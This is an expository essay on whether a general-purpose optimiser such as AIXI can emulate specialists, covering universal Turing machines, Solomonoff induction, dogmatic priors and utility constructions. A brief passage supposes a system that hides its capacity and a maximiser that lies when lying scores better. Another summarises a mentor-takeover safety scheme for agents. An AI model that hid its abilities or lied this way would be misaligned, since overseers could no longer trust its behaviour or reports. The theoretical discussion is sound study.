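# Whether a General-Purpose Optimiser Can Emulate Specialised Forms of Intelligence

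## What it means for one kind of intelligence to emulate another

A general-purpose optimiser is a system that can search for the best-scoring option in almost any kind of problem. Researchers in the theory of agents, a field between computer science and philosophy that studies what it is to act for a goal, disagree about whether such a system could also reproduce every narrower form of intelligence, from a chess program's search to a person's sense of someone else's pain. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that one machine can copy any other step by step, given a description of it. The dispute is about how far that result applies to intelligence, and much of it depends on what "emulate" means.

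### Agents, policies and optimisers

An agent is anything that observes and acts on its surroundings, which are called its environment. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) sets out to define intelligence for machines as well as people, using a framework in which the agent and environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is, and the agent responds with an action. Everything exchanged so far is the history. Formally, the agent is a function, π, that takes every possible history and returns an action or a set of probabilities over actions. This function is called a policy.

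Their example is a coin game. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess one. A more elaborate policy counts the heads and changes its guess if the coins look biased. The policy π can be anything that produces guesses, including an algorithm, an uncomputable function or a human pushing buttons.

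A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it. An expected utility maximiser picks the action a with the highest value of Σ P(o | a) × U(o), the sum over all outcomes o of each outcome's probability given a times its utility. If utility is money, guessing "one" in the coin game is worth an average of 50 cents a round, and each of the other guesses is worth 25 cents. An optimiser is any system that searches among options for the one that scores best by some criterion. An expected utility maximiser is one kind of optimiser, and a chess program that searches for strong moves is another, though its criterion applies only to chess.

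That makes the chess program a specialist, a system built or tuned for one class of problems and poor outside it. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. General intelligence is at the other end of the scale. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they measure it by adding up an agent's performance over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. On this measure Deep Blue ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. They do not know where a human would rank, because much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information.

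Last, a cognitive style is a way of reaching answers, such as explicit calculation, quick rules of thumb or empathetic simulation (working out another person's state by imagining oneself in it). Two agents can share a policy but differ in style. For example, one coin player guesses "one" out of habit, while another recalculates the odds every round and makes the same guess. Nobody who saw only their guesses could tell them apart.

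### The universal Turing machine

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) introduced the idea that one machine might emulate all the others. Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating on squared paper. It has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds a symbol, and it scans one square at a time. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move (if any) and the state to enter.

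Such a table is text, so it can itself be written on a tape. Turing wrote state number n as the letter D followed by n A's, and symbol number n as D followed by n C's, with D alone for a blank. The rule "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right and go to state 2" becomes DADDCRDAA. A machine's rules, joined by semicolons, form its standard description.

The universal machine is a single fixed machine that, given another machine's standard description on its tape, prints the same sequence that the other machine would print. After the description, it keeps a running record of the other machine's tape contents, scanned square and state. It takes the state and scanned symbol from the latest entry and compares them with one rule after another until one matches. It then marks that rule's instructions, writes a new entry with the change made, and repeats the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia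 of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes this as interpreting a program and then mimicking it, and points out that both program and behaviour are strings of letters for the universal machine to compare, copy and erase.

The universal machine can copy another machine only if it is given that machine's description. It does not work out the other machine's rules from its behaviour, and it cannot tell which machine would be worth copying for a given purpose. Anyone who argues from universal machines to universal minds therefore has to explain where the mind gets its descriptions. Being able to copy any machine also does not make it possible to predict what every machine will do. Turing proved in the same paper that no machine can determine, for every description, whether the machine described will keep printing digits for ever.

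### What copying costs

Emulation can also take longer than the original computation. If a machine with several tapes takes T steps, a machine with one tape may need on the order of T² steps to emulate it. In 1966, Hennie and Stearns showed in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* that a machine with two tapes can do it in on the order of T log T steps.

The original can move each of its tapes independently, but the copier has to keep all their contents on one storage tape, with the currently scanned symbols lined up under its reading head. If it shifted every symbol at every step, the total number of steps would climb back towards T². Hennie and Stearns divided the storage tape into areas that double in size with distance from the head (1 column, then 2, 4, 8 and so on), and left spare room in them so that most steps disturb only the nearest areas. A rearrangement that reaches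 the i-th area takes at most β × 2^i steps, where β is a constant, and the copier needs one at most T / 2^(i−2) times while copying T steps. Each area therefore adds at most 4βT steps, whatever its size. Only about log₂ T areas are used, so the total is at most a constant times T log₂ T.

A two-tape universal machine can use the same method, with a constant that depends on the machine it is copying. For a million steps, log₂ T is about 20, so the copy takes about 20 million steps times the constant, whereas squaring would give a trillion. This is an upper bound. Hennie and Stearns showed that their own method can do no better in the worst case, but a different method might. Either way, running a specialist whose program is already known takes little computation by the standards of theory, though the bound does not include the computation needed to find the program.

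### Three senses of "emulate"

People use "emulate" in at least three senses. Behavioural emulation means producing the same outputs as another system for the same inputs, including inputs that never arise, whatever the inner process. Process emulation means running the same inner steps. The most demanding sense requires the copy to have the same experience as the original, so that if the original is in pain, the copy is too.

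Researchers use "simulation" and "emulation" inconsistently. Hennie and Stearns use "simulation" to mean imitating a machine's operations one after another, which is process emulation. Researchers who hope to copy brains into software, the project described in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), tend to reserve "emulation" for copying the inner workings and use "simulation" for copying outward results.

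Two systems can behave identically in every possible situation and still process information differently. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that such a difference could make one system intelligent and the other not. His best-known example is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. Even the coin game would need a very large table. Twenty rounds have 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of results, and the table needs an entry for each, although the policy it encodes may be as simple as "always guess one".

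Legg and Hutter reply that the table would count as intelligent if it really did succeed across a wide range of environments, however absurd its construction. Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, concedes that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner process. These replies disagree about which systems should be called intelligent. A discussion of emulation needs only the weaker claim, which Legg and Hutter could accept, that systems with identical outputs can have different inner processes.

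We can conclude even less about experience from behaviour. Block cites Hilary Putnam's "super-super-spartans", imaginary people who feel pain but have no disposition to show it, and contrasts them with perfect actors who show every sign of pain but feel none. Whether copying the process would also reproduce the experience depends on one's theory of mind. Functionalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines them, hold that a state is a pain because of the role it plays in the system, not because of what the system is made of. If they are right, a copy that preserves all the roles also preserves the pain. Block doubts this because of cases such as a human-looking body run by a crowd of tiny operators who together reproduce a person's functional organisation. It is not obvious that such a body feels anything.

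### A chess engine, a rule-follower and an empathetic person

A chess engine looks ahead through moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move that leads to the best of them. A system emulates the engine's behaviour if it plays the same move in every position. A system that played better moves would beat the engine without emulating it. Emulating the engine's process is straightforward for anyone who has its code, since a universal machine can run it. But the copy will be slower, and in a timed game a copy that takes twenty times as long may lose. The question of emulating experience hardly arises for a chess engine.

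Another example is a strict rule-follower who never lies, whatever the consequences. To match this person's outputs, an expected utility maximiser would have to tell the truth in every possible case, including one where a lie would save a life. If it calculates each time that honesty has the highest expected utility, it will behave exactly like the rule-follower until such a case arises. Even if the two never diverged, their decision processes would differ, because the rule-follower only checks the act against the rule and doesn't weigh the results.

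The empathetic person is the hardest of the three to emulate. Someone sitting with a badly burned friend may know what to say and when to say nothing, partly because they imagine the burn. Their behaviour is difficult to match because it depends on the friend, their shared past and many small cues, and nobody has a standard description of it. Emulating the process would mean running something like the person's own machinery for pain with the friend's situation as its input. Emulating the experience would also require the copy to feel some of what the person feels. A perfect actor would match the behaviour but might have neither the process nor the experience.

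### Four questions that run together

Turing's construction shows that a general system with unlimited time and memory could emulate any specialist that is a computer program, provided the system is given that program. It could reproduce both the specialist's behaviour and the process that produces it. This result does not settle questions about experience, or about any minds that turn out not to be computable.

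Whether the system could do this efficiently is a separate question. A high score on Legg and Hutter's measure is no evidence that it could, because they deliberately leave efficiency out of their definition. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, uses a toy model to show why a general system might be less efficient to build. Suppose that intelligence comes in social, spatial and scientific kinds, each on a scale of 0 to 100, that a system's power is the product of its three scores, and that systems scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided system is the best one to build. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate how generality could be possible and still be a poor use of effort.

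A system that can emulate another form of intelligence may not choose to. Block distinguishes a disposition, which is what a system does in response to its inputs, from a capacity, which is what it would do if its internal states, such as its beliefs and desires, were also right for the task. A machine that believed it had something to lose by acting intelligently could keep the capacity and lack the disposition. Similarly, a maximiser may be able to behave like the person who never lies and still lie whenever lying scores better, which can look like inability from outside.

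Finally, whether a system must be able to emulate every specialist to count as general depends on what "general" means. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence requires no particular set of abilities. It treats intelligence as the effect of whatever abilities bring success, so an agent that could not emulate one specialist would score lower but might still rank very high. Someone who takes "general" to mean "capable of anything that any mind can do" would conclude from the same failure that the agent is not general, even if they agreed with Legg and Hutter on every fact about it.

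### Four positions

Some hold that a universal optimiser can emulate any specialist, because an agent able to pursue any goal in any environment could think in any narrower way whenever that served its goal. The ideal case of such an agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which is uncomputable. Others, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun in an exchange with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, hold that intelligence is always specialised and that so-called general intelligence is specialisation over a wider range. An intermediate view is that generality is the ability to build specialists, which one commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* described as a "skill acquisition module". Still others hold, as the philosopher David Pearce argued against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, that a mind cannot have certain kinds of understanding without the relevant experience.

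## The case that a universal optimiser contains every specialist

A universal Turing machine can run any specialist program it is given, but it cannot find the program. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, designed a predictor that doesn't need to be given a particular program. It starts with every possible program, gives shorter ones more weight, and adjusts the weights as data come in. Around 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action and named the agent AIXI. These two constructions are the best formal support for the view that a general-purpose optimiser already contains every specialist.

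### Solomonoff's mixture

A predictor, written ν, assigns a probability ν(x) to every finite string of symbols x. The string could be a weather record or the moves of a chess game, coded as bits. Solomonoff's mixture M is a weighted sum over all computable predictors:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

Here K(ν) is the predictor's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on some fixed universal machine. The factor 2^(−K(ν)) is the prior, the weight that ν has before any data. A predictor with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. The weights add up to no more than 1, provided that no program is the beginning of another. (Strictly, the sum covers a slightly larger class, the predictors whose probabilities a program can approach from below, because no program can list exactly the computable ones.)

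Solomonoff's own definition, as Hutter explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), was the probability that a universal machine prints a string starting with x when its input is coin flips. The flips produce a particular 10-bit program with probability 2^(−10), and longer programs are less likely, so short programs get more weight. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

No term in the sum is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one term:

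M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

This holds for every predictor ν and every string x, again up to a constant factor if M comes from coin flips. Its importance is clearer in terms of log loss, the usual score for such predictions. If a predictor gave probability p to the symbol that came next, its loss is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/8 costs 3. The losses over a string add up to −log₂ of the probability of the whole string. Taking −log₂ of both sides therefore gives

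loss of M on x ≤ loss of ν on x + K(ν)

The multiplier has become an additive term that does not depend on the length of x. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that the expected extra loss per symbol then tends to zero as data accumulate.

Suppose a specialist has a 1,000-bit description. Over a million symbols, M's total loss exceeds the specialist's by at most about 1,000 bits, or 0.001 bits per symbol. This bound comes from the specialist's starting weight in the mixture, which is 2^(−1000). Each new symbol multiplies every predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave the symbol, so a predictor that gave twice the probability its rivals did doubles its weight relative to theirs. The specialist therefore needs about 1,000 such doublings to dominate the mixture.

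The inequality covers all specialists at once, including ones that predict badly. A specialist can still beat M on some data. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the example of a machine that predicts only zeros, which has no loss on a string of zeros, while M always has some. But no computable specialist can beat M by more than roughly the specialist's own length in bits.

If one of the predictors, μ, generates the data, M's probabilities also converge to μ's. The squared differences between their probabilities for the next bit, summed over all time, total at most about ½ × ln 2 × K(μ) on average, or roughly 350 when K(μ) is 1,000 bits.

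The bound on outright mistakes is somewhat higher. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, M makes at most 2 ln 2 × K(μ) + 2 × √(E × ln 2 × K(μ)) more errors than a predictor that knows μ from the start, where E is the number of errors the informed predictor makes. If E is zero, M makes at most about 1,400 errors on a 1,000-bit source. If the 1,000-bit source is noisy and the informed predictor makes 100,000 errors in a million symbols, M makes at most about 18,000 more, so the error rate could rise from 10% to 11.8%.

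All these numbers depend on the universal machine that defines K, but changing the machine adds at most the length of an interpreter. In practice, the specialist's size is a more serious limit. A one-megabyte program has 8 million bits, but guessing at random on a million binary symbols loses only 1 million bits, so the bound is useless in that case. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) states that Solomonoff's method works once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the description of the program that generates it.

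### Learning a specialist from its outputs

The mixture can also learn to match a specialist's outputs, which is different from predicting as well as the specialist does. Suppose that someone records a chess engine at work as a sequence that alternates between positions and the engine's moves. The engine's program determines each move from the position. The positions can come from any source and may be far more complex than the engine, and Solomonoff's bound grows with the complexity of both.

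Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, use films to illustrate the problem. A program that tells black-and-white films from colour ones is fairly simple, but any realistic source of films is enormously complex, so the bound for the whole sequence is useless for predicting the labels. They prove that the errors on the labels still shrink. If a classifier has a k-bit program and runs within a fixed time limit, the sum of the label errors, each raised to a power γ greater than 1, is at most on the order of k^(1+γ) × (log k)^(2γ), whatever the inputs are. With γ close to 1, this bound grows roughly as k², compared with k for a whole computable sequence. They can prove a similar result for outputs of any fixed length, which would cover chess moves.

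The plain sum of the errors (γ = 1) can grow without limit, though very slowly, even if the right label is always 0. This does not happen with a modified mixture that takes the inputs as given and predicts only the labels. AIXI uses such a mixture, with its own actions as the inputs. For computable patterns in general, Bauwens and Kuznetsov's bound is exponential in k, and they do not know whether a better one exists.

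An ideal observer could therefore learn from examples alone to match a chess engine's moves or a strict rule-follower's answers. The guarantee covers only the cases that come up, and two programs that have agreed on every case so far can still differ on the next, so it falls short of full behavioural emulation. For example, the observer might watch a person tell the truth 10,000 times without seeing a case where a lie would have saved a life, and may then be unable to predict whether the person would lie in one.

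### From prediction to action

AIXI uses the mixture as its world model and plans against it. In each cycle k it takes an action aₖ and then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. Its decision rule is

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ

where ξ = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q that outputs o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ when the actions are a₁ … aₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is an environment program that takes actions and returns observations and rewards, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. So ξ (xi) is Solomonoff's mixture with actions as inputs, and only programs that reproduce the history so far contribute to it. The bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle, k, to the last cycle of the plan, m. Each Σ averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the best action in the resulting situation. The argmax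 at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

For example, suppose that one cycle remains and only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling. Under the 10-bit program, action A yields a reward of 0.6 and action B yields 0.5. Under the 12-bit program, A yields 0 and B yields 1. The expected reward is therefore 0.48 for A and 0.6 for B, so AIXI picks B, although A is better in the more probable environment.

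Hutter shows how to state sequence prediction, strategic games, function minimisation and supervised learning as environments for AIXI. In a board game, AIXI's alternating maximisation and summation amount to a chess engine's look-ahead, except that AIXI averages over the opponent's likely replies. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI beyond reward signals to any continuous utility function.

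The measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed uses the same ingredients:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent's policy, μ ranges over computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. AIXI has the highest possible score Υ (upsilon) more or less by construction, because it maximises expected reward under the same weights that Υ uses.

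An agent can earn the top score without containing every specialist. An environment with a 1,000-bit description has a weight of 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), so an agent that failed in it completely would lose at most that much from its score. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, accepts that a more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular benchmark. It claims only that AIXI must eventually win as the set of tasks broadens, given the same training data.

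The weights are also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, though, because under the no-free-lunch theorem all methods perform equally when averaged uniformly over problems.

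### The cost of finding the specialist

AIXI is uncomputable. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. It searches for proofs that a program never overestimates its own future reward, and in each cycle it follows the program with the highest estimate. Hutter argues that AIXItl is more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits. But it takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, because it tries every program of up to l bits.

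For problems with an exact specification, Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a method that avoids multiplying the running time in this way. It starts from any program p* that computes the right answer, however slowly, and runs three processes in parallel:

- Process A, with 10% of the computing time, generates all possible proofs in order of length. Whenever a proof shows that some program p always gives the same answers as p* and takes at most t(x) steps on input x, process A adds p and its time limit to a list.
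- Process B, also with 10%, works out the time limits on the list for the actual input and keeps track of the lowest.
- Process C, with the remaining 80%, runs the program with the lowest limit so far for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. It switches whenever process B finds a faster program, and it stops when a run finishes.

For any program p that process A could find, the total time is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time to compute t(x)) + c

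where d and c depend on p but not on the input. The factor of 5 comes from process C. The run that finishes may be up to twice as long as it needed to be, and the earlier, shorter runs together take about as long again, which makes 4 × t(x) steps. At 80% of the computing time, these take 5 × t(x).

Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The textbook method takes about 2n³ steps, and known faster methods take on the order of n^2.81. If a method exists that takes on the order of n² log n, Hutter's algorithm already runs about that fast on large enough matrices, even if nobody has found the method. Some problems have no fastest algorithm because there is always a faster one, and Hutter avoids this difficulty by ignoring programs that have no proof of correctness.

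However, Hutter calls the constants in his result "tremendous" and presents the result as a warning about notation that hides them. The additive term c is on the order of 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. A proof of 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters, makes c larger than 10^3,000. The multiplier d is 40 × 2^(ℓ(p) + ℓ(t)), where ℓ(p) and ℓ(t) are the lengths of the program and of its time limit, and for a 1,000-bit specialist it is more than 10^302. An older method, Levin search, gives each program a share 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the computing time, so a 1,000-bit specialist takes up to 2^1000 times as long as it would alone. Levin search also works only if answers can be checked quickly.

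The need for proofs also limits which specialists the algorithm can match. If p* is the code of a chess engine, Hutter's algorithm will approach the speed of the fastest program that provably plays the same moves. If p* is instead a program for perfect chess, the algorithm will not select an engine that merely plays well, because no proof can show that such an engine always finds the best move. Hutter also says that his theorem does not help with poorly specified problems, and nobody can write a specification for comforting a badly burned friend.

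Learning to match the same 1,000-bit specialist adds only about 1,000 bits of extra loss, which is negligible over a million observations, but finding it among about 2^1000, or 10^301, candidates would take an infeasible amount of computation. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. If each had tested a billion billion programs a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested about 10^116. Data can repeatedly halve the weight of the wrong programs, but only after the system has run them and compared their outputs with the data.

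### Learned approximations

Practical systems do not search every possible program. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that brute-force search fails in nearly every domain beyond toy problems, including chess, and that progress has come from better heuristics and priors. They suggest that training a large neural network to predict a vast range of data can approximate Solomonoff's mixture with limited resources, and that adding explicit planning would then approximate AIXI. They say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

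*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) bounds how much of the guarantee an approximation keeps. Let η (eta) be the approximate predictor's extra log loss in bits, averaged over the mixture. The predictor's total squared error in a particular environment μ is at most on the order of K(μ) + η × 2^(K(μ)). For infinitely many environments, some predictor with the same η has an error of that order. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits and η is one millionth of a bit, the second term is about 10^295, which leaves no useful guarantee for that environment. The proof takes a string that is very improbable under the mixture but certain to occur in one environment, and replaces the predictions after it with coin flips. This barely changes the average loss, because the string rarely occurs in other environments.

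Averaged over environments, with the same prior as in training, the extra squared error is at most about 0.7 × η. A learned predictor can therefore be almost perfect on average and useless in the kind of case where a rare specialist would do well. Li and Teng's remedy is to give an important family of tasks a fixed share λ of the training data. The penalty for that family is then on the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare it was before. If λ is 1%, the two terms are about 7 and 100 × η. Unlike the ideal mixture, which covers every specialist, this protects only the ones somebody thought to include.

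### Bad priors

The objections so far concern limited computation, and a defender could answer that an optimiser without that limit would still contain every specialist. That is fair for prediction, but unlimited computation is not enough for choosing actions. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of universal machine, which changes a predictor's error bound by only a constant, can make AIXI act badly.

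For any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", we can define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. A new mixture can then give ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. This mixture still gives every computable environment some weight, so it counts as a universal prior.

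An agent with this prior will follow π for as long as π's expected value is above ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. While it does so, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no evidence can shift weight from one to the other. A deviation would yield nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, and ξ has only ε/(1 + ε) of the total weight. If ε is 0.01, the agent expects less than 0.01 from any deviation, so it stays with a policy that yields 0.02 even if another would actually yield 0.9. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

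"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" proves that for any computable policy, there is a prior with which AIXI earns almost exactly what that policy earns, in every environment. This comes close to showing that a universal optimiser contains every specialist, but the result holds equally for worthless policies. If a policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI with the matching prior does the same, and a random guesser beats it. This problem does not arise for an agent that cares only about the next reward. The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence has the same weakness. With a suitable universal machine, a policy of doing nothing gets almost the highest possible score, and an AIXI built on one machine can get almost the lowest possible score on another.

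Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter also show that this does not set AIXI apart, because every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that always takes the same action. Any two different policies choose different actions after some history. One of the computable environments leads to that history, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 for ever if it takes any other, so the second policy does worse in that environment.

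### Irreversible mistakes

A predictor observes the next symbol whatever it predicted, so it always gets the evidence it needs to correct a mistake, whereas an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, but it need not learn anything about the value of policies it never tries.

The algebra also works out differently. Dropping all but one term of Υ, as in the argument for M, shows that AIXI's score is at least 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where π is a specialist in environment μ. With log loss, taking logarithms turned the factor 2^(−K) into at most K bits of added loss. Rewards are not logarithms, so here it remains a factor, and for a 1,000-bit environment it guarantees only about 10^(−301) of the specialist's reward. This bound applies to AIXI's average over all environments and implies nothing about how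 AIXI does in μ.

No cleverer proof could close the gap, because some mistakes are permanent. Imagine two environments. In one, pressing the left button first brings a reward of 1 for ever, and pressing the right button first brings 0 for ever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Both environments have short descriptions, and each has a perfect specialist with a very short program. But no agent can be sure of doing well in both, because the first action determines all later rewards and the agent must choose it before it has any evidence. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* states that no active agent can have a bound like the one for prediction errors.

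Evidence can also mislead an intelligent agent. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He hands over the note if the player says yes and pockets it if the player says no. Any intelligent player will be saying yes by the 13th round, but in that round the questioner shoots players who say yes. Someone not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means taking the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows, even though these sometimes fail. This is a reasonable definition, but it means that the most intelligent agent can lose to a very simple specialist, the policy of saying no in round 13, and have no chance to learn from the loss.

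More exploration would expose false threats like the one in the dogmatic prior, but it is also risky. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a proof that any agent guaranteed to eventually become optimal in every environment must at some point try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

### What defenders reply

Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, which makes it hard to exclude dogmatic priors on the grounds that they are contrived and nobody would choose one. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind these priors are unnatural. Requiring that a natural machine and a standard one be able to emulate each other with short interpreters doesn't exclude the dogmatic machine, which needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to run programs for the standard one, or 7 bits if ε is 0.01. For the standard machine to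 emulate the dogmatic one, the length of the interpreter depends mainly on the length of π, and "do nothing" is a short policy. The problem is still open ten years later. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent but still cites the dogmatic prior as a reason why AIXI may never come to act optimally.

Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and they suggest training on as much data from interesting sources as possible. Data would overcome the simplest dogmatic prior if the agent's history contained a single deviation from π after which rewards continued, because that would rule out the punishing environment ν. But the history may not contain such a deviation, and another prior could put the punishment in a situation the data don't cover.

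The defenders' case is stronger where mistakes are reversible. Leike and Hutter single out ergodic Markov decision processes, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get back to any state. If an agent's prior covers only these environments, and it looks further and further ahead as time goes on, it ends up acting as well as possible. A game one can replay indefinitely roughly fits this description. An agent called BayesExp adds periods of deliberate exploration to AIXI's rule. Its average shortfall from the best achievable reward goes to zero in every computable environment, not just ergodic ones, whichever universal machine it uses. However, an agent can meet this standard by falling into a trap, because the best achievable reward is then low. BayesExp also has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to reduce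 its reward or be dangerous.

Genewein and colleagues fall back on a more modest claim, that no agent gets more reward than AIXI on average under the universal prior. This is true, but it follows almost directly from how Hutter defined AIXI, and it does not imply that AIXI can match any particular specialist.

Ebtekar and Cohen's own proposal comes closest to a guarantee of that kind. Their agent can hand control to one or more mentors (people or trusted programs). The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a large loss, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below, and at random moments that become rarer over time.

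They prove that the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows hardly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps, so the proportion of such steps shrinks towards zero. They also prove a form of safety: the agent's own optimising never causes an unprecedented event with a simple description unless a mentor has caused it first. The agent therefore avoids any simply described trap that all its mentors avoid.

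These mentors are effectively specialists, so the theorem does show a universal agent keeping up with specialists in choosing actions. But it covers far fewer specialists than Solomonoff's theorem does. The agent keeps up only with its own mentors, and only after they have acted in its environment, while Solomonoff's mixture competes with every computable predictor without having observed any of them. The comparison also restarts at each step from the agent's current position, so it ignores opportunities the agent has already lost.

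## Whether a maximiser can act like a rule-follower or a satisficer

A chess engine specialises in a task, whereas strict rule-followers and satisficers differ from maximisers in how they decide, whatever the task. "Satisficer" is the economist Herbert Simon's term for an agent that takes any option that is good enough without looking for a better one. If a maximiser with the right utility function could reproduce both, that would be a reason to treat maximising as the general form of decision and the other two as special cases.

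### A utility function for any behaviour

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong's online draft *General purpose intelligence* claims that we can see any agent that makes a finite number of decisions as maximising some utility function. Armstrong was defending the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and wanted to show that an ideal maximiser such as AIXI could take on any goal. According to the draft, even many rule-based moral codes fit, because a utility function can score a perfect record of correct decisions as 1 and any other record as 0.

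The same method works for any agent. The utility function is defined over every history the agent could live through, including its own actions. It assigns 1 to a history if each action in it is one the agent might have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. The agent's own policy then has an expected utility of 1, the maximum. The method also covers an agent that tosses a coin between two actions, because both actions count as correct, but expected utility would be the same at any other odds.

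For a rule-follower, the 1-or-0 function works only until the first violation. Someone who believes in never lying but lies once under pressure will normally go back to telling the truth. The maximiser would have no reason to, since its utility is now 0 whatever it does. Giving every honest decision the same value would fix this, but then the maximiser would lie once to avoid two later lies of its own. A better function makes honesty worth 1/2 in the first decision, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on up to the last. Honesty in the present decision is then worth more than honesty in all later ones combined, so the maximiser never gains by lying, and if it does lie, it still has a reason to be honest next time.

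The objection to all this is that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. It ends up with an apple again, but has three pence less. We can still call it a maximiser if we suppose it most wants a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3. Similarly, a chess program that always resigns on the first move maximises a function that rewards early resignation. We therefore cannot predict anything an agent will do if we know only that it maximises some utility function.

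The construction also helps little with emulation. Writing the function for a particular rule-follower requires already knowing what it would do in every situation, much as Turing's universal machine needs a description of the machine it is to copy. The maximiser then only searches for the action that the function already marks as correct. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) raises a similar worry about defining goals as behaviour, since the agent then seems to need its intelligence only to carry out the policy that defines the goal.

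The journal version of the paper, Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), leaves out the claim about finite decisions. It says that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal. It also distinguishes a prescriptive utility function, which programmers give to the agent, from a descriptive one, which only summarises preferences the agent already has. The charge of triviality applies to descriptive functions. A prescriptive function affects the agent's behaviour, but programmers must be able to write it.

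### Rules that depend on what came before

The claim that an agent is a maximiser becomes informative once we limit what its utility function can depend on. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, the usual limit is a Markov reward, a number that depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The agent maximises the expected sum of these rewards, usually with later ones discounted.

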